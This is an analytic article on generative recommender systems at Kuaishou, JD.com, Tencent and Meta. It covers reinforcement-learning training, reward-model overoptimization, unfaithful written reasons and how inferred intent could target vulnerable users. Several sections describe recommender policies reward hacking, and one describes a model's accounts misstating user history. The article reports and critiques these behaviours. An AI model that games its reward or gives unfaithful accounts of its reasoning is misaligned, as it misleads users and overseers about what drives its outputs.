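| 128 | No | +4.61% | +1.11% | −12.75% |
| 128 | Yes | +5.22% | +1.49% | −15.06% |
| 512 | No | +6.32% | +1.66% | −15.54% |
| 512 | Yes | +5.88% | +1.75% | −13.88% |

A user sees only a few of the 512 videos. The engineers call selection by a reward model optional and do not specify whether these tests used it. I suspect the system used some score to choose the videos. If it had simply shown the policy's most probable ones, a wider search would probably have changed much less, because a search of 32 already finds most of them. If it did use a score, even the rows without reinforcement learning involve optimization for a reward, applied at each request instead of in training.

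With 32 candidates, average time per view rose by about 6% without reinforcement learning and 14% with it. Fewer, longer views are not harmful in themselves, since someone may watch one complete lesson on straightening a bicycle wheel instead of a dozen clips.

The trade-off disappeared when the engineers used the P-Score, which also counts responses such as likes. Users watched for 0.21% longer in the main app and 0.71% longer in Kuaishou Lite than with the same model without reinforcement learning, and they viewed 0.17% and 0.35% more videos, respectively.

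### A higher score and the same time in the app

The engineers reported "slight reward hacking" when they trained the policy on videos generated by its current version instead of by the pretrained model. The policy's average predicted view-through rose by 5.61%, but the gain in App Stay Time only went from 1.51% to 1.56%, a difference too small to be significant by Kuaishou's standard. The engineers blamed a poorly defined reward.

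Two of their other tests make the reward score look even less reliable as a guide:

| Change in training | Predicted view-through | Gain in App Stay Time |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search instead of random sampling | +1.5% | +0.60 points |
| 512 generated videos per user instead of 128 | +2.0% | +0.33 points |
| Videos from the current policy instead of the pretrained model | +5.6% | +0.05 points |

The change that raised the score most did the least to increase the time people spent in the app, and ranking all three changes by score gave the reverse of their order by time spent.

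The reward hacking has two possible explanations. The reward model may have overrated the videos that the policy learned to generate, so that people viewed them less often than predicted. Or the predictions may have been right, but viewing more of the recommended videos did not make people stay longer. The gain in watch time rose from 5.35% to 6.19%, which favours the second explanation. Comparing predicted with actual view-through would show which is correct, but the engineers report only the prediction.

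In either case, the A/B test exposed a gap between the reward score and measured engagement, because App Stay Time comes from users' behaviour rather than the reward model. The test could not show whether the extra watching benefited anyone.

### When codes stop naming videos

Reinforcement learning also damaged the codes that OneRec generates. After training, fewer than half of them belonged to any video.

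Kuaishou's engineers attribute this to updates that lower probabilities. Such an update lowers the penalized token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so most of the freed probability goes to the token that was already most probable. Suppose the policy gives its most probable token 90%, two other tokens that lead to real videos 5% and 4%, and an invalid token, which leads to no video, 1%. One large step against the 4% token changes the four probabilities to about 96.6%, 2.3%, 0.7% and 0.4%. The 5% token loses more than half of its probability although the reward model did not penalize it. The 4% token, which leads to a real video, is now only slightly more probable than the invalid one.

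To repair the damage, the engineers added a format reward. They picked 5 of every 128 generated codes and gave the valid ones an advantage of +1. They ignored the invalid ones, since penalties had caused the problem.

When the engineers rewarded the five most probable of the 128 codes, all five were soon valid, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell. This was reward hacking on a small scale, even though a code's validity can be checked without error. When they picked the five at random, validity across all 128 reached 95% and stayed there. App Stay Time rose by 0.13% and watch time by 0.30%.

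Blocking invalid codes during generation would have hidden the symptom without restoring the probability that real videos had lost.

### Why a score stops being a good guide

The general problem is called overoptimization, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). People could not judge every answer, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized a language model to raise the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first, levelled off and eventually fell.

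They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the large model's score roughly followed

true score = d × (a − b × d)

For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. The constant a describes how much real improvement the policy gains at first, and b describes how quickly errors cancel it. In the version without the logarithm, with invented values of 1 for a and 0.2 for b, quality peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to its starting level at d = 5, although the proxy's score may still be rising.

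This happens because selecting for a high score also selects for errors that make the score too high. Of 512 videos, the one with the highest predicted view-through is probably better than average, but the reward model has probably also overrated it.

Kuaishou's results resemble the flat part near the top of such a curve. They come closest to a decline in the test with 512 candidates, where reinforcement learning raised predicted view-through by 2% but the gain in watch time shrank from 6.32% to 5.88%. App Stay Time still rose slightly, so this is weak evidence that the policy had passed the peak.

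### What the weight of a KL penalty does

The usual protection against overoptimization is the KL penalty from the objective behind DPO. Its weight, β, determines how far a difference in reward can change the policy. For two items A and B, the best policy under that objective satisfies

π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp( [r(A) − r(B)] / β )

Suppose there are only two items, A and B. The reference policy shows them equally often, and A's reward is 0.5 higher. At a weight of 1, A becomes exp(0.5) ≈ 1.6 times as likely as B, so its share rises from 50% to 62%. At a weight of 0.1, A becomes exp(5) ≈ 148 times as likely, and its share exceeds 99%.

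The formula treats a real preference and a reward model error the same way. If users actually like A and B equally and the difference of 0.5 is an error, a weight of 0.1 still nearly removes B from the feed. A weight of 1 limits the damage but also limits what the policy can learn when the reward model is accurate.

In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not noticeably improve the true score at any given distance from that point.

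### Whether supervised training can replace the penalty

Instead of a KL penalty, OneRec uses the loss from the supervised training that runs alongside reinforcement learning. This loss also limits the model's drift to some extent, but it penalizes low probability on the training examples rather than divergence from a reference model.

The KL penalty increases when the policy shows videos that the reference policy would rarely have shown, while the supervised loss increases when the policy gives too little probability to videos in the logs. Suppose the policy moves 30% of its probability to one high-scoring video that never appears in the logs and scales everything else down proportionally. The supervised loss rises by about 0.36, whichever video it is. The KL penalty, before weighting, is about 1.5 if the reference policy gave that video a chance of one in a thousand, and 3.5 if it gave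 one in a million.

The supervised loss therefore protects well against forgetting what people watch, but less well against the most likely form of reward hacking, in which the policy favours unfamiliar videos that the reward model has overrated.

The logs also change as responses to OneRec's own recommendations enter them, whereas a fixed reference policy would not move with the model. But the logs contain real responses, so a video that scores well and then disappoints people should gradually lose support.

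Experiments on public data suggest that a supervised loss is not always enough to prevent reward hacking. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six reinforcement-learning methods on reviews from Amazon and the games shop Steam. All six used the same reward model and the same supervised loss, with a weight of 0.1, partly to reduce reward hacking. For each user, the policy generated 32 items, and the 5 that the reward model ranked highest received a reward of 1.

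The researchers, some of whom work at Kuaishou, counted a run as collapsed if the share of users whose next item was in the top ten fell more than two percentage points below its best value. That is a large drop, because the share was below 10% to begin with. On Steam, five of the methods collapsed in all three of their runs. Only Gradient-Bounded Policy Optimization, the researchers' own method, which is related to the one in OneRec-V2, never collapsed.

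A recommender can collapse without reward hacking, because the training method itself can damage it regardless of any errors in the reward model. In the Amazon tests where the researchers tracked the updates, accuracy fell sharply just as updates that lower probabilities began to outweigh those that raise them. Kuaishou explains its invalid codes the same way.

Accuracy improved before the collapse. On Steam, the supervised model put the right game in its top ten in 7.6% of cases, while the six methods peaked at between 8.7% and 9.1%. A company could keep most of this gain by checking the policy against real choices and stopping training before it collapses. Simply training the policy to copy the reward model's preferences among candidates also avoided collapse, though this was tested with only one run on each Amazon dataset. That approach and the researchers' method each led on six of twelve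 measures.

OneRec's supervised loss is probably a stronger restraint than the one in these experiments, since OneRec applies reinforcement learning to only 1% of its users. But Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that stable training does not correct a faulty reward. A method may become better at optimizing an evaluator that has the same flaws as before.

### Deciding when to trust the ranker

*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese online retailer JD.com, tests how often a reward model is worth following. Its reward model is the kind of ranker that already orders products in production. Such rankers learn from products shoppers have seen, so they can be unreliable for new or obscure ones.

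On average, the ranker provided almost no useful signal for improving the policy. When the policy generated 50 products for each shopper, the product the shopper actually chose had an average position of 15.8 in the policy's order and 15.3 in the ranker's. With 128 products, the ranker's order was slightly worse than the policy's.

The ranker's effect varied widely around the average. In the 42% of cases where the policy had placed the right product outside the top third of its 50 candidates, the ranker moved it up by an average of 11.4 places. The published averages imply that the ranker moved the right product down by about 7.5 places in the other 58%.

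Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because almost any other ordering will look better on cases selected because one ordering got them badly wrong. In the difficult cases, the product's average position was 30.1 in the policy's order and 18.7 in the ranker's, an improvement of 11.4 places. A random shuffle would have put it at about 25, so roughly five of those places required no skill. The other six or so are evidence that the ranker was useful.

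Based on this, the researchers designed AdaGRPO. It applies supervised training to every example and adds reinforcement learning only if two conditions hold:

- The policy ranks the right product outside its top third.
- The ranker places the right product in its top third and puts products unrelated to the shopper in its bottom tenth.

In the test with 50 products, only 11.6% of cases met both conditions. In effect, the method lets the ranker's scores influence the policy only when there is evidence that they agree with a real choice.

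AdaGRPO raised the share of cases with the right product in the top ten from 11.01% to 12.18% at the best point in training. By the end of training, the share had fallen to 11.63%, losing almost half of the gain. The cause could be overoptimization that the two conditions did not prevent, or ordinary overfitting. In a live test, product page views rose by 0.43%, and click-through and time spent also increased.

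### Rewarding a match with real behaviour

Another JD.com team removed the reward model altogether. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OxygenREC-v2*, argue that a ranker scores unfamiliar recommendations unreliably, which lets a policy raise its score without recommending anything better. Their reward instead measures how closely a generated code matches that of a product the shopper really engaged with:

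R = Σₜ ωₜ × hₜ

hₜ is 1 if token t is correct and 0 if not. The weights ωₜ sum to 1 and decrease with each token, because the first token determines a product's broad category. If each weight were half the one before, a three-token code with the first two tokens correct would score 4/7 + 2/7, or about 0.86.

The system generates several sequences for each shopper and reinforces only the one that matches best. This avoids directly penalizing the others, a kind of update that Zheng and colleagues associate with collapse.

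Exact matches are rare, so the team added a second source of guidance. During training, a copy of the model also receives up to two products that the shopper later clicked, added to the basket or bought. This helps the copy predict better tokens, and the ordinary model learns from its predictions. Applying this guidance at every position in the code gave worse results than applying it only where the copy's predictions were unusually certain or uncertain. Restricting each type of guidance to about 20% of positions worked best.

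OxygenREC-v2 scored slightly higher than a version that used the ranker's scores as its reward. It put the right product first in 5.64% of cases, against 5.54%, and had it among 512 candidates in 44.14% of cases, against 43.09%.

But OxygenREC-v2 also had a new form of pretraining that the ranker version lacked. With that pretraining and supervised training alone, the model scored 5.52% and 43.65%, so the new reward and guidance added only 0.12 and 0.49 percentage points. The offline test also measures matches with logged behaviour, which the new reward trains the model to produce, so a good result was to be expected.

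The only live evidence for the new post-training is one test on product pages. The value of sales rose by 4.25%, just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the change in the share of users who bought something was too small to distinguish from chance. The larger gains in purchase rates, of 1.6% to 4.4% on five other parts of the site, came from the pretraining.

A reward based on logged behaviour accurately reflects what a shopper did, but it gives full credit only for products she engaged with, and those had to be products she had seen. Kuaishou's feedback reward in OneRec-V2 partly avoids this limit because the new policy chose some of the videos that users respond to.

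### Applying the reward at request time

A company can also leave the policy unchanged and use the reward when a user makes a request. Kuaishou's reward model selects from finished candidates. Reward-guided decoding applies the reward earlier, while the system is still generating a code. At each step, it multiplies a token's probability by exp(v/β), where v is the reward predicted for the items that the partial code could still become. The search then keeps branches with high predicted reward that the policy alone would have dropped.

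Engineers can change or remove such a reward immediately, without retraining. But a KL penalty or supervised loss applied during training does not limit it. If the candidates were independent samples, showing the best of n would move the output away from the policy by a KL divergence of

log n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 2.5 for 32 candidates and 5.2 for 512. Kuaishou's candidates come from a beam search and the user sees several of them, so the numbers don't apply exactly. Still, a company could train its policy cautiously and then optimize hard when selecting among the candidates.

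Selecting from finished candidates can't add items that the policy failed to generate, just as the later stages of a cascade can't add items that earlier stages left out. In one JD.com experiment, re-ranking 512 candidates by predicted behaviour raised the share of cases with the right product in first place from 4.11% to 4.88%, but the share with the right product anywhere among the candidates stayed at 43.66%.

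OxygenREC-v2 can change which candidates it generates at request time, without a reward model. Before generating, it receives an instruction that names the behaviour JD.com wants, such as a click or an order. When Tang and colleagues set the instruction to "order" for everyone, the model found products that people had ordered in 53.0% of cases, about as often as before. It found products that people had only clicked on in 34.5% of cases, down from 43.0%. JD.com can therefore use one model for different business goals on different pages, changing only one token to switch goals.

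### Content farms and the user's good

Many accounts on Kuaishou clip and repackage other people's videos. The company calls these accounts viral content farms. When OneRec ran without its usual filters, their share of what users saw rose considerably, even as OneRec outperformed the old system on several business measures.

To reduce that share, the engineers lowered the reward for such videos whenever their share exceeded a chosen limit, by multiplying the P-Score by a factor between 0 and 1. In the earlier example of a group with rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, suppose the last video comes from a content farm and the factor is 0.5. Its reward falls to 0.35, and its advantage falls from 1.60 to about 0.51. Training still makes the video more probable, but much less strongly.

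Exposure to viral content fell by 9.59%, while watch time and App Stay Time remained stable. The size of the earlier rise in exposure is unknown, so it is unclear how much of it this drop reversed.

The P-Score predicts behaviour, and people may well have watched these videos as much as it predicted, so the reward model had not obviously made a mistake. In that case, the result would have passed an A/B test that measured only engagement. Kuaishou noticed the problem because its staff had a view about which videos belonged on the platform. They said they were worried about the platform's health, so the case shows that Kuaishou can act on values other than engagement, but not that it acts on what users would want for themselves.

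A more accurate reward does not close the gap between engagement and what is good for the user. AdaGRPO and OxygenREC-v2 both tie the reward more closely to users' actual behavior, which should make a recommender better at producing clicks and purchases.

In a simple model, whether a better reward helps a person depends on the correlation, c, between their engagement with videos and their endorsement of them on reflection. Suppose both follow bell curves across the videos the person might see. Selection that raises engagement by g standard deviations then changes endorsement by c × g standard deviations on average. For someone with a c of 0.5, a better reward that increases g from 1 to 1.5 increases the benefit from 0.5 to 0.75. For a man trying to stop gambling, c might be −0.2, and the same improvement would increase the harm from 0.2 to 0.3. An A/B test that measured engagement would record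 the same gain for both.

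## Recommenders that reason about intent: OneReason and Tencent's TGR

Suppose the man who is trying to stop gambling starts watching videos about how to quit. The recommenders described so far may well detect the change, but they represent it only in numbers that nobody can interpret. Those numbers could mean that he wants to quit or that he will watch anything about gambling, and the two call for very different recommendations. Kuaishou and Tencent have since built recommenders meant to reason about what a user wants. Kuaishou's can write its conclusions in ordinary language before making recommendations.

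### Why item codes leave nothing to reason in

Language models solve many problems better when they first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, because each step becomes input for the next. OneRec can't do this because its vocabulary contains only item codes, so anything it wrote before a recommendation would be a list of more videos. If a woman is preparing for a cycling trip, OneRec could list clips about chains, brakes and panniers, but it couldn't state that she is preparing for a trip. It can't learn this from her history either, since the history records what she watched next but not why.

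Kuaishou's engineers first added language to their recommenders in *OneRec-Think* (2025) and *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025). They trained models on item codes mixed with text and on general reasoning problems. The models learned to describe a user's interests before naming an item. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) states that this "thinking mode" had no significant advantage on recommendation benchmarks over answering directly.

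The engineers had not expected this. They suggest that the models had only weakly learned what the codes meant in words, and that the reasoning they were trained on was poorly structured. They cite an analysis of OpenOneRec that gives a related explanation: the longer the model writes, the more the patterns it learned from ordinary text outweigh the evidence in the user's history.

OneReason, the next model, addresses the first cause by training Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on a further 578 billion tokens. It learns what single tokens of a code mean, what the first two mean together, what whole items are about and why people move from one item to another. The engineers had to simplify the descriptions because three tokens can't record an exact price or a line of on-screen text, and a model trained to recover such details would learn to invent them. For example,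 they replaced exact prices with price bands.

### Reasons written by a model that knew the answer

To address the second cause, Kuaishou had another language model, the teacher, write examples of good reasoning. Each example has three steps:

1. Summarize the person from her profile and history.
2. List a few interests that might explain what she does next. Lists of one to five worked better than lists of 10 or 20.
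3. Compare them and settle on the most likely.

One published example lists six possible interests for a middle-aged woman who buys household goods, each supported by videos or products from her history, and selects home cleaning and clothes for her child. She had recently searched for, clicked on or bought things in both categories, but had only watched videos about property.

The teacher also saw the item the user chose next and was instructed to write as if it hadn't. This guarantees reasoning that leads to the right item, but the teacher wrote it by working backwards from that item. Kuaishou's engineers scored the examples for leaks of the answer, accuracy about the user's history, and how well the conclusions matched the answer. A good rationalization would also score well on that last measure.

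Supervised training on these examples made thinking mode worse than answering directly. With advertisements, for instance, the model found one the user later engaged with in 9.16% of cases when it reasoned first and 15.73% when it answered directly.

### Reinforcement learning on whole accounts

During reinforcement learning, OneReason tries out its own accounts of a user's intent. Most recommendations miss, so it needs many attempts to learn from hits, and writing a new account for each attempt would be slow. It therefore writes several accounts per user and generates many item codes from each, and GRPO compares their rewards.

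A code earns a reward only if it matches an item the user really engaged with. The engineers multiply that reward by a diversity factor:

(number of different first tokens − 1) / (number of codes generated − 1)

If an account leads to 8 codes with 5 different first tokens, each correct code gets a reward of 4/7, or about 0.57. If all 8 begin with the same token, a correct code gets no reward. The factor pushes the model towards accounts that cover several of a person's interests.

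The engineers first trained a specialist model for each of four domains: videos, products, advertisements and live streams. They report that thinking mode consistently beat direct answers within a single domain, but in their results for lists of 64 recommendations, thinking mode found a smaller share of the right items in three of the four domains.

The advantage became consistent only after the engineers trained a single model on accounts generated by the specialists. They kept only the accounts that had led to a correct item and passed a quality filter. *推荐系统走向新范式* (2026), publicity for a Kuaishou event carried by the Chinese outlet Caijing, describes many rounds of this kind of improvement, whereas the technical report describes one sequence of specialist training followed by merging.

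The table gives the share of test cases in which at least one of 64 recommended items was among those the user engaged with next:

| Domain | Supervised, direct | Supervised, thinking | Final, direct | Final, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 1.33% | 0.71% | 2.08% | 2.41% |
| Products | 3.94% | 2.18% | 5.20% | 5.47% |
| Advertisements | 15.73% | 9.16% | 17.56% | 17.78% |
| Live streams | 18.05% | 16.43% | 21.01% | 21.10% |

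In the final model, writing out reasoning before answering adds 0.09 to 0.33 percentage points. The same training improved direct answers by 0.75 to 2.96 points, so the model gets most of the benefit without writing out its reasoning.

A separate experiment supports the same conclusion. The engineers kept the amount of training text fixed, replaced some direct examples with ones that included reasoning, and then tested only direct answers. The success rate rose from 18.12% to 20.32% for live streams and by smaller amounts for videos and products, but fell slightly for advertisements. Learning from explanations can apparently improve the model's predictions even when it answers without explaining.

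Kuaishou tested OneReason for 10 days on 5% of live traffic in part of its local-services advertising. As an extra source of candidates, OneReason raised revenue by 4.53%. When the engineers also fed its predictions into OneRec, revenue rose by 8.23% and impressions by 10.33%. Revenue per impression therefore fell by about 2%, and the extra revenue came from more impressions. Kuaishou compared OneReason with the existing system, so the test can't show how much thinking mode contributed.

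### Reasoning before the request arrives

A model makes another pass through its network for each token it generates, and a written account takes hundreds of tokens, while an item code takes three. Tencent allows each stage of its recommenders only tens of milliseconds, which is too little time to write an account while the user waits.

Kuaishou's solution is to run OneReason in advance, on data that it refreshes daily or hourly. The system stores the predicted items, and a ranker later scores them alongside OneRec's fresh recommendations. OneRec can also use OneReason's predictions as an extra input. If there is no stored prediction, the system uses OneRec alone.

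Another approach reduces the work that remains at request time. *Separating Thinking from Spelling for Efficient Generative Recommendation* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2026) found that beam search could take up to 91% of generation time with 100 candidates, because the whole network processes every partial code. In Deco, their design, a large network reads the history once and condenses it into two vectors, and a two-layer decoder then generates all the codes from those vectors. "Thinking" in the title means reading the history, and the model doesn't write out any reasoning.

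On seven public datasets, Deco was about as accurate as the full-size models or better, and it handled 3.2 to 8.6 times as many requests when 95% of them had to finish within 50 milliseconds. It generated 1,000 candidates faster than the larger model it learned from could generate 100. A company could use the saved computation for a better model of the user or a wider search, and either would raise optimization pressure. The two vectors are no easier for people to read than the profiles in older recommenders.

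### Tencent's reason tokens

TGR-Reason, Tencent's system for reasoning in advance, uses "reason tokens" that are semantic IDs rather than words. In *TGR*, these IDs represent items that a separate model, the Think model, predicts the user will want.

The Think model is based on a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. During training, it takes two extra internal steps after reading a user's history, and Tencent's engineers score each step on how well it predicts the first token of the next item's code. They remove these steps in production because the accuracy gain remains without them. Any reasoning is by then part of the model's parameters, and the engineers describe it as "amortized, not deliberative".

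The results reach the live recommender in four stages:

1. The Think model predicts several complete item codes for each user and stores them. A daily job updates users whose records are out of date, and a faster service can update selected users within seconds.
2. When a user opens the app, the live recommender looks up the stored codes. If there are none, it works as before.
3. It compares the codes with the user's own history and gives more weight to those that fit. It does this separately for each level of the code, so one prediction can influence the broad category and another the details.
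4. It inserts the result as a hint before it generates each token. The number of generated tokens and the width of the search stay the same.

The reason tokens help new users most. In offline tests on one of Tencent's content platforms, the live recommender alone put the right item first for 4.51% of new users. Adding reason tokens raised that to 26.06%. Across all users, the share rose from 33.85% to 43.39%.

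In a live test, the exposure-to-conversion rate for new users rose by 13.09%. *TGR* gives no base rate, so the increase in percentage points is unknown. The effective consumption rate, a measure of how often a recommendation leads to meaningful use, rose by 1.75%.

The live gain is much smaller partly because a later ranker reorders the candidates in the full system, so which item the model puts first matters less. The share of new users with the right item anywhere in the top 50 rose from 69.49% to 77.53%, a relative gain of 11.6%.

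These tests compare the recommender with and without the hints. The hints bring in a second model with a language model's general knowledge, so the gain can't be credited to reasoning alone. Whatever the cause, reason tokens shorten the period when the platform can predict little about a new user, which increases optimization pressure on people who have barely started using the service.

### Whether the written reasons cause the recommendation

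An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the recommendation. OneReason generates its explanation before the item code and uses it as part of the input for that code, so the explanation can influence the choice. But the model also has access to the user's whole history and could reach the same item without relying on the explanation.

*OneRec-Think* claims that its model's reasoning guides the recommendation rather than justifying it afterward. The paper reports that items recommended from intermediate points in the reasoning closely matched the text. This is weak evidence of causation, because the user's history could have produced both the text and the items.

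Kuaishou's later test is better. For the item that a user actually chose, the engineers behind OneReason calculated

gain = log P(item | history, account) − log P(item | history)

If the account doubles the item's probability, the gain is log 2, or about 0.69. The average gain was negative in all four domains after supervised training and positive in all four after the final stage. The final model's accounts therefore affect its predictions and, on average, improve them.

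When the engineers gave the final model the account one segment at a time, it came close to its best prediction after only a few segments. In one example, a student watches shooting games and once clicked an advertisement for another, *Delta Force*. The game appears as a possible interest in the second step of the account. The engineers observe that the last step, which is supposed to weigh the alternatives, only gives reasons for that choice.

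An account can also help the model while misinforming a reader. The engineers checked whether the items the model cited as evidence were really in the user's history. For products, the share found there fell from 97.92% after supervised training to 83.33% in the final model, even though the final model's recommendations were more accurate. Training rewarded accounts that led to the right item, and an account can do that even when it misstates the user's history.

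A more direct test would edit the account and keep the history unchanged. If an engineer changed "shooting games" to "phone reviews" and the model still recommended *Delta Force*, the stated reason would not be what drove the choice. The four checks in *OneReason Technical Report* don't include this test, so they show that the accounts are useful but not that they are faithful.

### A stated intent that a user could correct, or a company could exploit

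Written reasons are useful because people can read them. If the man who is trying to quit gambling saw "interested in betting" among the reasons written about him, he could object, and an auditor could search for such statements across many users. Written reasons might also prevent mistakes. In one of Kuaishou's examples, a phone plays children's cartoons in the morning, cooking videos before dinner and sport late at night. The written reasons include the inference that several people share the phone and a warning against merging them into one profile.

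Faithfulness matters to users because correcting OneReason's account of their interests would help only if that account controlled the recommendations. If the model could still reach the same item from the user's history, deleting "interested in betting" might change the explanation but leave the betting videos in place.

Written reasons can also identify a user's weakness. Another of Kuaishou's examples describes a woman who spends a long time in live shopping streams and responds to limited-time offers. According to the example, the reasoning should first establish which hosts she trusts, what she usually buys and when promotions occur. This could help her find things she wants at a good price, but it would also show how to sell to someone who has trouble resisting limited-time offers.

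Inferences about a person are easier to reuse elsewhere when they are written in words, though a numerical profile can predict the same purchases. Staff can search for everyone whose written profile mentions money trouble, and another system can read the profile and act on it. A model that works with meanings can also go beyond a person's past behavior, as OneReason did with *Delta Force*. Such a model might infer from a man's gambling videos that he needs money and recommend a loan, even if he had never looked at one.

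The reward largely determines which of these uses training favours. OneReason's reward depends on engagement. If the man watches a betting video that evening, a correct description of him as wanting to quit earns nothing, while a description of him as a keen gambler may earn the full reward. Over many such evenings, training would favour the second description.

The closest thing to a user control in this work is a case study in *OneRec-Think*, where the model adapts its recommendations during a conversation. OneReason's engineers also trained it on about 103,000 instruction-following examples involving item codes, which could help a later version obey a request such as "no more betting". In the deployment they describe, however, the live recommender receives the predicted items but not the written account, and users have no chance to read or correct that account.

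## One model for many products: Meta's GEM

Kuaishou's OneReason supplies predictions to one other recommender, and Meta's GEM (Generative Ads Recommendation Model) does something similar for hundreds of other models. GEM is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then used for many tasks. It is too slow and expensive to rank ads while a user waits, so Meta uses it to train the smaller models that rank them in each part of Facebook and Instagram. What GEM learns about a person in one product can therefore affect the ads she sees in another.

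Despite its name, GEM generates neither advertisements nor item codes. It predicts clicks and conversions, so it resembles HSTU more than OneRec.

### Learning across products

GEM learns from people's responses to ordinary posts as well as to ads (Meta, 2025). Its inputs include histories of up to thousands of events, the user's age and location, and the ad's format. Training on several products together gives the model more examples of clicks and conversions, which are rare compared with the billions of interactions Meta records every day. For example, Meta says that responses to video ads on Instagram improve predictions for the Facebook feed.

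Suppose the woman who repairs bicycles watches tool ads on Instagram but uses Facebook only to keep up with her family. A model trained only on Facebook activity would be unlikely to show her an ad for a chain tool on Facebook. GEM can pass along information from her Instagram activity to help choose her Facebook ads.

*Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more centralized version. Each surface (a place where ads appear, such as Instagram Stories) and each type of prediction used to have its own system. One central model now predicts clicks and conversions across all surfaces. The 2025 version already learned from several surfaces, and the smaller models still rank the ads, so the change may be less abrupt than it sounds.

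The model has also grown. According to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), GEM has trillions of parameters in its embedding tables and billions in the rest of the network. Within 12 months, Meta quadrupled the computation used to train it, partly by using its processors twice as efficiently.

*Kunlun* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the architecture behind the new version. It argues that a production system can't rely on a user's history alone, as HSTU does, partly because Meta's business and infrastructure depend on other features. Each layer of Kunlun therefore uses facts about the user and the ad to adjust how it processes the history, then summarizes the history and combines the summary with those facts. Kunlun also records the time between events, since a click from yesterday means something different from a click last month. It raised Meta's top-line metrics by 1.2%.

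### How the smaller models learn from GEM

The basic method is distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the predictions of a large one (the teacher). A real user either clicks on an ad or doesn't, so each recorded outcome is only a 1 or a 0. GEM's prediction of, say, 3% gives the student a better idea of how likely the click was. The student trains on both:

loss = error against what the user did + λ × error against GEM's prediction

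The weight λ determines how closely the student follows GEM. GEM teaches Meta's major ranking models directly. For other models, GEM first teaches an intermediate model for one domain, which then teaches the smaller ones. Some small models also reuse parts of a larger network.

GEM's predictions can be out of date by the time a student uses them, or be suited to a different product. Meta corrects them with a Student Adapter, a small component that compares GEM's predictions with the latest outcomes. If GEM predicts a 2% chance of a purchase for a group of ads but 3% of users recently bought, the adapter learns to raise such predictions before the student trains on them.

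Distillation became less effective as GEM grew. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopFM*, measure this with the transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = improvement in the small model ÷ improvement in the large model

If a new GEM lowers its own prediction error by 0.5% and a student's error falls by 0.1%, the ratio is 20%. At Meta, the ratio kept falling as the foundation models grew. The engineers attribute this to the fact that a single number can't hold much of what a very large model has learned.

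LoopFM, which Meta added to GEM in the 2026 version, gives the student more information in four steps:

1. When GEM processes a past encounter between a user and an ad, the system saves the numbers produced inside its network. There may be 100,000 to a million of them.
2. A second network compresses them into a short vector, and the system stores each number in the vector with only 4 bits.
3. The system arranges the vectors by user and by date. It might keep the latest 200 from the past 30 days.
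4. The student receives this sequence as an extra input when it ranks a new ad. GEM doesn't need to process the new ad at all.

The stored record can be small. With 32 numbers per vector, the size used in the public tests, 200 vectors take up 3.2 kilobytes, so records for the 3.6 billion people who use Meta's apps each day would fit in about 12 terabytes. Meta's own vectors may well be larger, and its engineers list storage among the method's drawbacks.

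The LoopFM paper divides the information the student gains into three parts:

gain = information in the user's history + information from features only GEM has − information lost in compression

The middle term is the one that connects products, because GEM has access to data from across Meta's services that a given student may lack, and the stored vectors carry some of that information to the student.

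Inside Meta, LoopFM roughly doubled the transfer ratio. The public tests suggest that much of its benefit comes from the first term. On a dataset of ads from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, LoopFM raised a small student's AUC from 0.5843 to 0.6233. Adding a plain list of the user's past ads instead raised it to 0.6186, which is 88% of LoopFM's improvement. For a student as large as its teacher, the plain list gave 96% of the improvement. The teacher in this experiment had only about 6 million parameters, so GEM's vectors may well add more.

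### What Meta says it gained

Li and colleagues credit GEM with 18.9% more conversions and a 12% higher click-through rate across Meta's ads. For "targeted users", they also report conversion gains over the past year of 5.8% on Facebook, 4.1% on Instagram and 1.6% for actions outside Meta's apps.

Rijo (2026), in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*, points out that in its announcement Meta gives no baseline for the main figures, doesn't define "targeted users", and doesn't say whether the smaller gains are part of the 18.9%. According to the trade publication AdExchanger, Meta says the gain of roughly 19% has come since last year.

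Meta has announced other gains along the way, including one that Social Media Today reported for a new ranking model on Instagram:

| Period or date of announcement | What Meta credited | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | GEM's launch | Conversions up 5% on Instagram and 3% in the Facebook feed |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | New model for Instagram's feed, Stories and Reels | Conversions up 3% |
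| January 2026 | Twice as many GPUs for training GEM, and a new sequence architecture | Clicks up 3.5% on Facebook, conversions up more than 1% on Instagram |
| Second quarter of 2026 | All improvements to ad ranking on Facebook | Clicks up 8.3%, conversions up 15.7% |

These gains overlap and cover different ads, so adding them up would be misleading. The technical papers give a better idea of the effect of a single improvement. Meta credits three LoopFM launches with 0.5%, 1.03% and 1.22% more conversions, and Kunlun's gain in top-line metrics was similar. Reaching 18.9% would take about 17 successive improvements of 1%. With its resources, Meta could plausibly manage that in a year, but it has not published tests showing that it did.

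Conversions can rise without ads persuading more people to buy. If GEM shows a bicycle light ad to a woman who has already decided to buy one, Meta may count a conversion that would have happened anyway. Meta sells advertisers a separate feature, incremental attribution, intended to focus on conversions that the ad caused. If most of the reported gain comes from finding people who were about to buy, GEM has put less pressure on users than one might infer from the figures.

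### GenRecs and the end of targeting

In March 2026, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said the company was mostly not yet using language-model architectures for ranking and recommendations, as Digiday's *‘Not a big part of the work’* reported. By October, Meta had announced GenRecs, which uses language models to describe ads and an adapted language-model design to find ads for each user.

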